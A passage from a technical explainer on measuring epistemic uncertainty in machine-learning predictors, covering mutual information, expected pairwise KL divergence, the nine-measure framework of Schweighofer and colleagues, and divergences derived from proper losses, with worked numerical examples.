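# Epistemic uncertainty as the posterior-weighted divergence between models, and what it says about when a predictor is unreliable

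## Probabilistic predictors, plausible models and two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a predictor's uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model of the world is right. The rest comes from chance, which is why a fair coin is unpredictable even to someone who knows its odds. Machine learning researchers try to measure epistemic uncertainty to know when to distrust a prediction, since the predictor's own probabilities can be misleading about that.

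A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. One such network might take a photograph of a mole and return a probability for each possible diagnosis. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, opens with a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class. Such an answer may go unquestioned, but if a model reports high uncertainty, a person can step in before anyone acts on its answer.

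We cannot tell from the 95% alone whether it is reliable. Training fits the network's probabilities to the training examples. On an input far from all of them, the network still returns probabilities that add up to one, but the examples did little to determine those values. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with several models that explain the same training points equally well but assign a distant test point to different classes. Any one of them might assign its class a high probability, so the uncertainty is visible only when we compare the models.

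Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on. Covariate shift changes the inputs, as when a model trained on daylight photographs is given night ones. Concept shift changes how outcomes depend on inputs, as when a new virus spreads and the same symptoms start to indicate a different disease.

### Plausible models and their average

The probabilities that a model gives to the possible outcomes for one input are its predictive distribution:

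p(y | x, w)

Here x is the input, y is a possible outcome, and w stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The vertical bar means "given". A neural network may have billions of parameters, but a model with just one is enough to show the difficulty. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of an epidemic whose infection rate nobody knows exactly. Many rates fit the early case counts, and each rate gives a different model. These models may forecast nearly the same number of cases for next week, so it hardly matters which one a health ministry picks for that forecast, but their forecasts for three months ahead may be far apart.

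Bayesian statistics turns "fits the early counts" into a number. Before seeing any data, the analyst gives each candidate model a probability, the prior p(w). The training data D then change it according to Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The factor p(D | w) is the probability that model w assigns to the observed data. The divisor p(D) only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. If the only two candidates have equal priors, and the data has probability 0.02 under the first and 0.01 under the second, their posteriors are two thirds and one third. A model is plausible here when its posterior is not negligible.

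An analyst who does not want to bet on a single candidate can average their predictions, counting each in proportion to its posterior. This is the model average, or posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, w) × p(w | D)

The sum runs over the candidate models. When parameters vary continuously, as infection rates do, an integral replaces it. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that a single model's predictive distribution represents chance in the outcome but not doubt about the probabilities themselves. Averaging over models makes some allowance for that doubt, but it combines the doubt with chance in a single set of probabilities, and nobody can separate the two from those probabilities alone.

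### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Surprise is the usual basis for measuring how uncertain a distribution is and how far apart two distributions are. If a forecaster gives an event probability q and the event happens, the surprise is −ln q nats, where ln is the natural logarithm. The surprise is 0 when q is 1, 0.105 nats when q is 0.9, 0.693 when q is 0.5, and 2.303 when q is 0.1.

Entropy is the average surprise for a forecaster who expects the distribution p when outcomes really do follow p:

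H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The entropy of a yes/no prediction is highest, at 0.693 nats, when both answers have probability 0.5. It falls to 0.325 nats when "yes" has probability 0.9, because "yes" is then hardly surprising and "no", though surprising, is rare.

Cross-entropy covers the forecaster with the wrong expectations. Outcomes follow p, but the forecaster expects q:

CE(p, q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

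The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the price of that mistake, the surprise over and above what was unavoidable:

KL(p ‖ q) = CE(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

If "yes" comes up 90% of the time and the forecaster expects it 50% of the time, the average surprise is 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.325 is unavoidable, so the divergence is 0.368. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. If the forecaster expects "yes" 90% of the time and it comes up 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.511 nats.

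Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, whatever the cause. Engineers who had to defend safety calculations for nuclear plants and waste stores needed to separate the causes well before machine learning researchers did.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, from risk analysis

Schweighofer and colleagues divide predictive uncertainty into two types and credit the distinction to risk analysts including Vesely and Rasmuson in 1984, Apostolakis in 1991 and Helton in several papers of the 1990s. In *Treatment of Uncertainty in Performance Assessments for Complex Systems*, Helton (1994) called the two types stochastic and subjective. Stochastic uncertainty arises because the system can behave in many different ways, and subjective uncertainty arises because the analysts lack knowledge of quantities they need for their calculation.

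*Uncertainty Analysis in the 1996 Performance Assessment*, by Helton, Anderson and colleagues, describes how analysts separated the two kinds of uncertainty in the safety case for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The safety case covers a regulatory period of 10,000 years. Part of the risk depends on how often, when and where people will drill into the site, and on whether a drill strikes pressurised brine. The analysts gave these future events probabilities and treated the uncertainty about them as a property of the system. The calculation also needed 57 inputs that the analysts knew only imprecisely, such as permeabilities and gas generation rates. They assumed that these inputs have fixed values and attributed the uncertainty about them to their own limited knowledge.

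Each set of values for the 57 inputs produced a curve giving the probability that a release of radioactive material exceeds any given size. The analysts sampled many sets of values and computed the mean of the resulting curves. This structure is nearly the same as in the earlier formulas, with each curve corresponding to one model's predictive distribution and the mean curve to the model average. The mean curve does not show how widely the individual curves are spread.

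Helton, Anderson and colleagues list "aleatory" and "epistemic" as alternative names, and these became the usual terms, though machine learning mostly uses "aleatoric". *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces them to the Latin *alea* (dice) and the Greek *episteme* (knowledge). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome and remains even when the right model is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right.

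Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes uncertainty about how many times a relief valve will operate before it fails as aleatoric, and uncertainty about the valve's true failure rate as epistemic. The lecture also gives industry-wide counts that show how much the epistemic part can vary. Explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452. Both estimated failure rates are well under 1%, so the part due to chance is similar. But one more failure would have raised the estimate for the valves by a third, and the estimate for the generators by only about half a percent.

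Most people who have examined the distinction closely think it depends on the modeller and is not a fact about the valves or rocks themselves. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, yet someone who knew the full physical state of the coin in the air could predict how it lands with better than even odds. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if not. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise call the split a modelling convention that depends on the class of models and the input features the modeller has chosen. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring one more feature can make what looked like noise predictable.

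In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US National Research Council panel on earthquake hazard compares two ways of modelling earthquakes at a site in the eastern United States. One treats them as random events spread evenly over a region. The other uses individual faults whose number, location and state of stress are uncertain. Because so little is known about the faults, both approaches give about the same total uncertainty and mean hazard, but the epistemic share is much larger in the fault-based model. The panel concluded that the division of uncertainty into two kinds is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic.

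The distinction is still useful, but the amount of epistemic uncertainty is therefore always relative to a set of candidate models. A user who sees "low epistemic uncertainty" can conclude that those models agree, but not that they were the right models to consider.

### Two models and two inputs

Two models, A and B, illustrate the difference. Each has a posterior probability of one half, and both answer a yes/no question. The table gives the probability of "yes".

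| | Model A | Model B | Model average | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 nats |
| Input 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 nats |

On input 2 the average is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as on input 1. A user who sees only the model average, or its entropy, cannot tell the two inputs apart.

Now suppose that someone finds out which model is right. On input 1, the expected surprise stays at 0.693 nats, because both models give fifty-fifty. On input 2, it drops to 0.325 nats, whichever model is right. Hofman and colleagues interpret epistemic uncertainty as this reduction, the loss that a learner can expect to avoid by being told the true probabilities. The remaining 0.325 nats are aleatoric, because knowing the true probabilities doesn't determine the outcome. If A is right, for example, "no" still comes up one time in ten.

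Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic makes no difference to a single bet. In the National Academies panel's example, a rational person should bet the same way before a coin is flipped, when the uncertainty is aleatoric, as after it has landed but is still hidden, when the uncertainty is epistemic. The same holds for inputs 1 and 2, where the chance of "yes" is 0.5 either way. The distinction matters when the person can do something other than bet, such as wait, run another test or pass the case to an expert. Any of these might settle which model is right on input 2, whereas the models already agree on input 1. Schweighofer and colleagues' measure, an integral over the plausible models, is therefore positive on input 2 and zero on input 1.

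Saying that knowledge could resolve an uncertainty is a weaker claim than saying that more training data would, although many definitions treat the two as equivalent. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent predictive uncertainty, finds that definitions of epistemic uncertainty vary widely, with some authors treating it as whatever is not aleatoric. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two of the common definitions conflict. It constructs a case in which the outcome depends entirely on a hidden binary fact, and ordinary training data contain no information about that fact. Because the outcome involves no chance, the measure that compares models classes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty as epistemic. Yet no amount of ordinary training data reduces this uncertainty, while a single observation of a different kind removes it.

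Input 2 could be a case of this kind. If the training data contain nothing about whatever separates A from B, a million more such examples will leave both models at one half, and it would be more useful to look for evidence elsewhere.

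## The definition of epistemic uncertainty as an integral

On input 2, two equally plausible models gave "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. To express that disagreement as a number, we have to decide what to compare each model with, how to measure the distance, and how much each model counts. Schweighofer and colleagues combine these decisions in one integral over the candidate models:

EU(x) = ∫ d(p_ref, p_w) × p(w | D) dw

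EU(x) is the epistemic uncertainty at input x, and p_w is short for p(y | x, w), the predictive distribution of the candidate with parameters w. We compare each candidate's prediction with a reference prediction, p_ref, using a divergence d, such as the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

### The terms of the integral

The divergence excludes uncertainty due to chance. If two models both assign a probability of 50% to each of two outcomes, their predictions are as uncertain as possible, but the divergence between them is zero, so the pair adds nothing to the integral. The divergence also doesn't depend on the distance between the models' parameters, so it is zero for an input whenever two networks return the same probabilities, even if their parameters are entirely different.

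The posterior weight p(w | D) keeps absurd models from contributing much to the integral. A large enough network can produce any diagnosis for any photograph with suitable parameters, so some model always disagrees with the reference. Most such models fit the training data badly, so they have almost no weight.

Each model contributes its posterior weight times its divergence from the reference, so a large enough divergence can make up for a small weight. Suppose the reference model has posterior 0.60 and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9. A second model, with posterior 0.39, assigns it 0.8, and a third, with posterior 0.01, assigns it 0.001. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.037 nats for the second model and 5.892 nats for the third. After weighting, they contribute 0.014 and 0.059 nats. The model with one percent of the posterior accounts for four fifths of the total, yet a handful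 of models drawn at random from the posterior would probably not include it.

Schweighofer and colleagues use the KL divergence for d, although other divergences fit the same form. They derive two versions of the integral, which differ in the reference prediction. Both start from an expected cross-entropy.

### Before anyone has chosen a model

In the epidemic example, a health ministry that is unsure of the infection rate can trust a forecast only if the plausible rates lead to roughly the same forecast.

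To measure the ministry's uncertainty, think of a prediction as two random steps. First we draw a model from the posterior, and then we draw an outcome from that model. The overall probability of each outcome is the model average, written p̄ from here on, and the total uncertainty is its entropy:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y)

The average p̄(y) appears twice. Outside the logarithm, we can replace it with its definition, the posterior-weighted mean of the candidates' probabilities p_w(y). Then we take that mean outside the sum over outcomes:

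H(p̄) = ∫ [−Σ p_w(y) ln p̄(y)] × p(w | D) dw = ∫ CE(p_w, p̄) × p(w | D) dw

The entropy of the model average is therefore the expected cross-entropy between a candidate and the average. Since any cross-entropy is an entropy plus a KL divergence, the integral splits in two:

H(p̄) = ∫ H(p_w) × p(w | D) dw + ∫ KL(p_w ‖ p̄) × p(w | D) dw

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty, the expected entropy of the prediction from a model drawn from the posterior. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, with the model average as the reference prediction. Information theorists call it the mutual information between the outcome and the model, because it measures how much learning one tells us, on average, about the other.

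On input 2, the model average is 0.5. Each model's divergence from that average is 0.368 nats, so the mutual information is also 0.368 nats. Adding the aleatoric uncertainty of 0.325 nats gives 0.693 nats, the entropy of the average. On input 1, both models predict the average, so the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can check the 0.368 by calculating how much one outcome would reduce the entropy over models. Beforehand, each model has probability one half, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the outcome is "yes", Bayes' rule raises the probability of model A to 0.9 and lowers that of model B to 0.1, and a "no" does the reverse. Either way, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats, a drop of 0.368.

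### When a model is already in use

A ministry that has already picked an infection rate, or a hospital that has bought a diagnostic network, wants to know instead how far its particular model might be from the truth.

Write p_g for the given model's prediction and p* for the prediction of the true model, the one that generated the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues take the total uncertainty to be the cross-entropy between the two:

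CE(p_g, p*) = H(p_g) + KL(p_g ‖ p*)

Nobody knows p*, but the posterior gives the probability that each candidate is the true model. Averaging over the candidates gives the second version of the measure:

∫ CE(p_g, p_w) × p(w | D) dw = H(p_g) + ∫ KL(p_g ‖ p_w) × p(w | D) dw

The entropy doesn't depend on w, so it comes out of the integral. The remaining integral is the epistemic uncertainty of the given model. If model A is used on input 2, half of the posterior lies on A, at a divergence of zero, and half on B, at a divergence of 1.758 nats, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.879 nats. On input 1 it is again zero.

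The derivation changes what "aleatoric" means. The first term is now the entropy of the given model's prediction, so an overconfident model has low aleatoric uncertainty however random the outcome is. If a model assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer, only the second term can reveal the problem, and only if some plausible model predicts something different.

The two versions can give very different values for the same input. Suppose ten infection rates fit the early counts equally well. Under nine of them, the chance that hospitals will be full in three months is 0.9, and under the tenth it is 0.1. The mutual information is 0.146 nats. The second version gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.176 nats if a ministry uses one of the nine rates, but 1.582 nats if it uses the tenth. Mutual information depends only on the input and the posterior, whereas the second version also depends on which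 model the ministry uses.

The same integral works for numerical forecasts. A model might forecast case numbers as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If all plausible models have the same variance, the KL divergence between two of them is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². For example, three equally plausible models with different rates might forecast 200, 198 and 204 cases for next week, each with a standard deviation of 20. The first model's epistemic uncertainty is then 0.008 nats. For a date three months away, the same models might forecast 1,000, 900 and 1,300 cases, each with a standard deviation of 100, and the first model's epistemic uncertainty is 1.67 nats.

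The order of the arguments is debatable. In KL(p ‖ q), outcomes follow p while the forecaster expects q. KL(p_g ‖ p_w) therefore describes a world in which outcomes follow the ministry's model while the forecaster expects the candidate's. The ministry is in the reverse position, since it expects p_g while outcomes follow the truth. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, discuss the reverse order, which several other groups use under the name "pointwise risk". They prefer their own order because its aleatoric term is the entropy of the model in use, which anyone can compute, rather than that of an unknown true model. But the reverse order is more natural for someone who bears the losses from forecasting errors, because it gives the expected extra loss. On input 2 both orders give 0.879, since the two models mirror each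 other. If model B said 0.5 instead of 0.1, model A's epistemic uncertainty would be 0.184 nats in the paper's order and 0.255 in the reverse order.

### Three predicting models and three stand-ins for the truth

The 2024 paper derives both versions from the cross-entropy between the prediction in use and the true model's prediction. To compute it, we must choose which model makes the prediction and what to substitute for the unknown true model.

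The predicting model can be a given model, the model average, or a new model drawn from the posterior for each prediction. Few people would run a system the third way, but it describes the situation before a model is chosen. The aleatoric term in this third case is the mean entropy of the candidates. It is also the best estimate of the true model's entropy given the posterior, although the true value may be higher or lower.

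The stand-in for the truth can be one particular model, the model average, or every candidate in turn, weighted by its posterior probability. Combined with the three choices for the predictor, this gives nine measures. The table lists the epistemic uncertainty under each measure for input 2, in nats, with A as the given model and B as the particular model that stands in for the truth.

| Predicting model | One model as the truth | Model average as the truth | Each candidate as the truth in turn |
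|---|---|---|---|
| Given model | 1.758 | 0.368 | 0.879 (uncertainty of a given model) |
| Model average | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 (reverse mutual information) |
| Model drawn from the posterior | 0.879 | 0.368 (mutual information) | 0.879 (expected pairwise KL divergence) |

On input 1, all nine values are zero.

The expected pairwise KL divergence is the average divergence between two models drawn independently from the posterior. On input 2, the two draws are the same model half the time, when the divergence is zero, and different models the other half, when it is 1.758 nats. Reverse mutual information swaps the arguments of the KL divergence in mutual information, averaging KL(p̄ ‖ p_w) instead of KL(p_w ‖ p̄).

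A single model is a poor guess at the truth, but the first column is still useful because users sometimes need a comparison with one particular model. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of speculative decoding, where a small language model drafts text and a large one checks it. The large model's prediction then serves as the truth. A company could likewise compare a new model with the one it will replace.

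In the middle cell, the model average is both the prediction and the assumed truth, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input. The total uncertainty on input 2 is still 0.693 nats, the same as for mutual information, but all of it counts as aleatoric.

Some cells can be infinite, because KL(p ‖ q) is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to an outcome that p considers possible. In the last column, a single plausible model that gives "yes" zero probability can be enough to cause this. Mutual information avoids the problem because it measures divergence from the average, which includes every candidate in proportion to its weight and so gives some probability to any outcome that a plausible candidate does. It also can't exceed the entropy of the average, which is at most 0.693 nats for a yes/no question. Of the nine cells, only mutual information and the cell that is always zero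 are guaranteed to be finite. A given model's divergence from the average can be infinite, because the posterior may give that model no weight.

### Why the expected pairwise KL divergence is a sum

In the table, 0.368 and 0.511 add up to 0.879. The same relation holds on every input, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write E_w for the posterior-weighted mean over models, and let q be any fixed prediction. The average divergence from the candidates to q is a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

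E_w KL(p_w ‖ q) = E_w CE(p_w, q) − E_w H(p_w)

Cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, because CE(p, q) just weights the surprises −ln q(y) by p(y). Averaging the cross-entropies is therefore the same as taking the cross-entropy of the average, and E_w CE(p_w, q) = CE(p̄, q). Now add and subtract the entropy of the average:

E_w KL(p_w ‖ q) = [H(p̄) − E_w H(p_w)] + [CE(p̄, q) − H(p̄)]

The first bracket is the mutual information, by the earlier decomposition of H(p̄). The second is KL(p̄ ‖ q). So for any q:

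E_w KL(p_w ‖ q) = mutual information + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

Finally, let q be the prediction of a second model drawn from the same posterior, and average over that draw as well. The left side becomes the expected pairwise KL divergence, and the last term becomes reverse mutual information:

expected pairwise KL = mutual information + reverse mutual information

In the line before the last step, KL(p̄ ‖ q) is zero when q equals the model average and positive otherwise. The average is therefore the single stand-in for the truth that minimizes the posterior-weighted divergence between the candidates and q, and the minimum is the mutual information.

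It follows that the expected pairwise KL divergence is never smaller than mutual information. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, credit this bound to Malinin's 2019 doctoral thesis and point out a practical use for it. When several models each forecast a number as a bell curve, their average is usually not a bell curve, and mutual information has no tractable formula. The expected pairwise divergence is still easy to compute, because the KL divergence between two bell curves has a tractable formula.

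The relation holds only if both models come from the same posterior. In practice, people often select the predicting models for accuracy and the candidate true models for variety. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that many of the relations between the nine measures then break down.

### From choosing data to judging predictions

Researchers first used mutual information to decide which data to collect. In active learning, the learner picks the examples that a person should label, and tries to learn as much as possible from few labels. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) traces the information-theoretic approach to Lindley in 1956 and cites MacKay's 1992 work. This approach picks the example whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior over parameters the most.

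That entropy is very hard to compute for a model with many parameters. The learner would also have to update the posterior for every possible label of every candidate example. Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information. They computed the entropy of the average prediction and subtracted the average entropy of the predictions. This requires only one posterior and the probabilities of outcomes. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it selects the input on which plausible parameters "disagree about the outcome the most".

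An older method, query by committee, also uses disagreement: several models vote, and the method picks the input with the most even split. But votes don't record confidence, so models that barely lean towards "yes" or "no" can produce the same split as models that are certain. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a block of pure noise on the boundary between two classes. Query by committee did poorly on it, as did a method that used only the entropy of the average, because both select noisy inputs as if their labels were informative. On average over the classification datasets they tried, every competing method needed more labelled examples than mutual information to reach the same accuracy.

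The method began outside deep learning. *BatchBALD* (2019), a paper on labelling many examples at once, notes that the score it builds on requires only a Bayesian model. In 2017 Gal and colleagues used that score with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network to get several different predictions from it. The score was first used to choose which examples to label, and later to judge which predictions to distrust. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* credits Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis and a 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues, among others, with making the decomposition popular as a measure of predictive uncertainty.

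*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that a learner that chooses data with this measure can use its labels to learn about parameters that hardly affect the predictions anyone needs. This is a serious flaw in a method for collecting data, but it matters less to someone who already has an input and wants to know whether plausible models agree on it.

Reverse mutual information arose from a computational problem. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) studied systems that translate or transcribe sentences. A vocabulary of K words allows K^L sentences of length L, too many to sum over, so the measures have to be estimated from samples. Mutual information and the expected pairwise KL divergence average over outcomes from each model separately, so estimating them exactly requires sentences from every model. Reverse mutual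 information averages over outcomes from the model average, so the sentences that the combined system already produces are enough to estimate it. The estimate approaches the exact value as the number of sentences grows.

### The dispute over the model average

Malinin and Gales held that only mutual information divides total uncertainty "cleanly" into two parts. With mutual information, total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the mean entropy of the individual models' predictions. The expected pairwise KL divergence has the same aleatoric part but a different total, and reverse mutual information has no clean aleatoric part.

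Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, call this conclusion mistaken. They propose the expected pairwise KL divergence as a better measure, which makes the total uncertainty the expected cross-entropy between two models drawn from the posterior. On input 2 that total is 0.325 + 0.879 = 1.204 nats, well above 0.693 nats, the maximum entropy of a yes/no prediction. Whether this is a defect depends on what the total is for. It is the expected surprise for a forecaster who relies on one model drawn from the posterior while outcomes follow another random draw, but a forecaster who uses the model average should expect a surprise of only 0.693 nats.

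Their main objection is that mutual information treats the model average as the true model, although the average may match no plausible model. At input 2, for example, the right probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, but the average is 0.5. With case numbers, averaging two narrow bell curves centred on 900 and 1,300 gives a curve with two humps, which neither model forecasts. In this view, reverse mutual information is the part that mutual information leaves out.

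Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a machine that lights up red or green when someone presses a button. Suppose we know that the colour is always the same, but not which it is. One model predicts red with probability 1 and the other predicts green with probability 1, so a single press would remove all the uncertainty. The mutual information is 0.693 nats, and the expected pairwise KL divergence is infinite. They consider infinity the correct answer because anyone who picks the wrong model will see an event to which that model assigned zero probability.

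Mutual information can also be the same for very different patterns of disagreement. Suppose about 53% of the posterior is split evenly between a model that gives "yes" probability 1 and one that gives it probability 0, and the rest is on a model that gives it probability 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.325 nats and the mutual information is 0.368 nats, all the same as on input 2. The pairwise measure distinguishes the two cases, since it is infinite here and 0.879 nats on input 2.

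However, two inputs with infinite scores can't be ranked against each other, and a single model that is certain of its prediction can make the score infinite even if its posterior probability is one in a billion. Neural networks normally give every outcome some probability, which keeps the score finite but makes it depend on extremely small numbers. If a model that disagrees with the others lowers an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion, its contribution to the score can roughly double, though few datasets would let us distinguish those two probabilities.

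The main objection is also much weaker when the average is used for prediction. KL(p_w ‖ p̄) is the extra surprise of a forecaster who expects the average while outcomes follow candidate w. Mutual information averages this extra surprise over the posterior, which requires no assumption that the average is the truth. The objection depends on reading the first argument as the predictor and the second as the truth. Mutual information therefore suits someone who predicts with the average, while the given-model version suits someone who relies on a single model. Later experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues also support matching the measure to the predicting model on familiar data.

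Direct comparisons of the two measures have given mixed results. In the paper that proposed the pairwise measure, Schweighofer and colleagues tested both on photographs chosen to defeat image classifiers. The pairwise measure was better at telling these from ordinary photographs in seven of eight comparisons, though in one of the seven the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. In 2024, largely the same group tested the measures in active learning on handwritten digits. Mutual information performed best of the epistemic measures, and the pairwise and reverse measures performed worst. The group repeated the objection to the model average in that paper but granted that, for flexible models such as neural networks, the average is often a good stand-in for the truth.

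## The choice of divergence

KL divergence is only one way to measure how far apart two predictions are. Replacing it in the integral with another divergence changes the scores by different factors for different inputs. This can change how the inputs are ranked, and therefore which cases a user sends to an expert.

Most of the alternatives come from loss functions, which assign a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. KL divergence comes from the log loss, −ln q(y), which measures the surprise at the outcome.

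### From a loss to a divergence

A loss is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose that "yes" has probability 0.9, and that the loss is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. Reporting 0.9 gives the lowest average loss, 0.09, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.10 for reporting 1. The absolute difference isn't a proper loss, because forecasters do better by exaggerating: reporting 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.18, and reporting 1 gives only 0.10.

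Write ℓ(q, y) for the loss of forecast q when the outcome is y. If outcomes follow p, the expected loss is

L(p, q) = Σ p(y) ℓ(q, y)

An honest forecaster expects L(p, p), the generalised entropy, written H_ℓ(p). With log loss, it is the ordinary entropy. As *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains, every proper loss also has a divergence, which is the expected loss beyond that minimum:

d(p, q) = L(p, q) − H_ℓ(p)

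For a yes/no question, we can show the divergence on a graph. If we fix the report q and plot the expected loss against p, the true probability of "yes", we get a straight line, because the expected loss is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the loss after "yes" and the loss after "no". The generalised entropy is a curve that never rises above any of these lines and touches the line for report q at p = q. Each line is therefore a tangent to the curve, and the divergence is the gap between them. With squared loss, the curve is p(1 − p). The line for a report of 0.5 is flat at 0.25 and touches the curve at its peak. When p is 0.9, the curve is at 0.09, so the gap is 0.16.

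A gap between a curve and its tangent is a Bregman divergence, after Lev Bregman, who introduced the family in 1967. The usual formula turns the curve upside down, with G = −H_ℓ:

d(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q) × (p − q)

With more than two outcomes, a tangent plane replaces the line. *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization* (2017) shows that each proper loss has a corresponding Bregman divergence and vice versa, and that one is strict exactly when the other is.

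Now take the model average as the reference prediction and average the divergence over the candidates. The last term of the formula disappears, because the candidates' deviations from their own mean cancel out:

E_w d(p_w, p̄) = E_w G(p_w) − G(p̄) = H_ℓ(p̄) − E_w H_ℓ(p_w)

This is a Jensen gap, the amount by which the average of a convex function exceeds the function of the average. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, and the same subtraction gives an epistemic uncertainty for any proper loss. Hofman and colleagues conclude from the formula that epistemic uncertainty can't fall if the candidates spread out while their average stays the same, and that with a strictly proper loss it is zero only when all the candidates agree. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) derives from propriety alone that the average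 remains the single prediction closest to the candidates.

### Four divergences on the same predictions

On input 2, where two equally plausible models give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, log loss gives the mutual information, 0.368 nats. Squared loss gives 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which is the variance of the two predictions. The Brier loss, which Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, sums the squared errors over all outcomes. For a yes/no question this is twice the squared loss, so it gives 0.32.

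Zero-one loss is 1 if the outcome that the forecast ranked highest fails to occur, and 0 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.9, a report of 0.6 does as well as one of 0.9, because both rank "yes" highest. On input 2, someone who guesses from the average is wrong half the time, and someone who knows the right model is wrong one time in ten, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.4. But it is zero whenever every plausible model ranks the same outcome highest. If one model gives "yes" 0.99 and another 0.51, the epistemic uncertainty under zero-one loss is zero, although the models imply error rates of 1% and 49%. The mutual information for the same pair is 0.188 nats.

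The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two predictions is the average of the KL divergences from each prediction to the distribution halfway between them. It does not come from a loss. It is the same in either order and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693) nats, even if the two predictions have no possible outcome in common.

The name also covers a version for more than two predictions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes that this version is the usual estimate of mutual information from an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of several AI models, gives the upper limit of this version as the logarithm of the number of models or the number of outcomes, whichever is smaller. The mutual information from five models therefore cannot exceed 1.609 nats,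 even with a thousand possible diagnoses.

Using the two-prediction Jensen–Shannon divergence inside the integral gives a different measure. Gillis and Trappenberg include its expected pairwise form in their survey. On input 2, it is 0.184 nats, compared with 0.879 for the expected pairwise KL divergence. Because it is bounded, no single extreme model can dominate it. However, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is not the excess loss of any proper loss. For a fixed report, the excess loss plus the generalised entropy must be a straight line in the true probability, and no choice of entropy makes this hold for the Jensen–Shannon divergence at every report. The score therefore doesn't measure the expected loss from not knowing the right model.

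The table compares input 2 with two other pairs of equally plausible models. Every row except the second gives the average divergence from each model to the model average. The rows have different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Divergence | 0.9 and 0.1 (input 2) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.99 and 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, model to average (mutual information) | 0.368 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
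| KL, average to model (reverse mutual information) | 0.511 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| Squared difference (variance) | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Zero-one excess | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.102 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

All five divergences rank input 2 highest, but they differ on the other two pairs. KL and Jensen–Shannon rank the pair 0.99 and 0.79 above the pair 0.6 and 0.4, squared loss ranks the two pairs equally, and zero-one loss ranks 0.6 and 0.4 higher.

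### The two directions of KL divergence

Deriving the divergence from a loss puts the truth first and the forecast second. For a given model, this gives KL(p_w ‖ p_g), the reverse of the order that Schweighofer and colleagues prefer, and the two orders penalize different mistakes.

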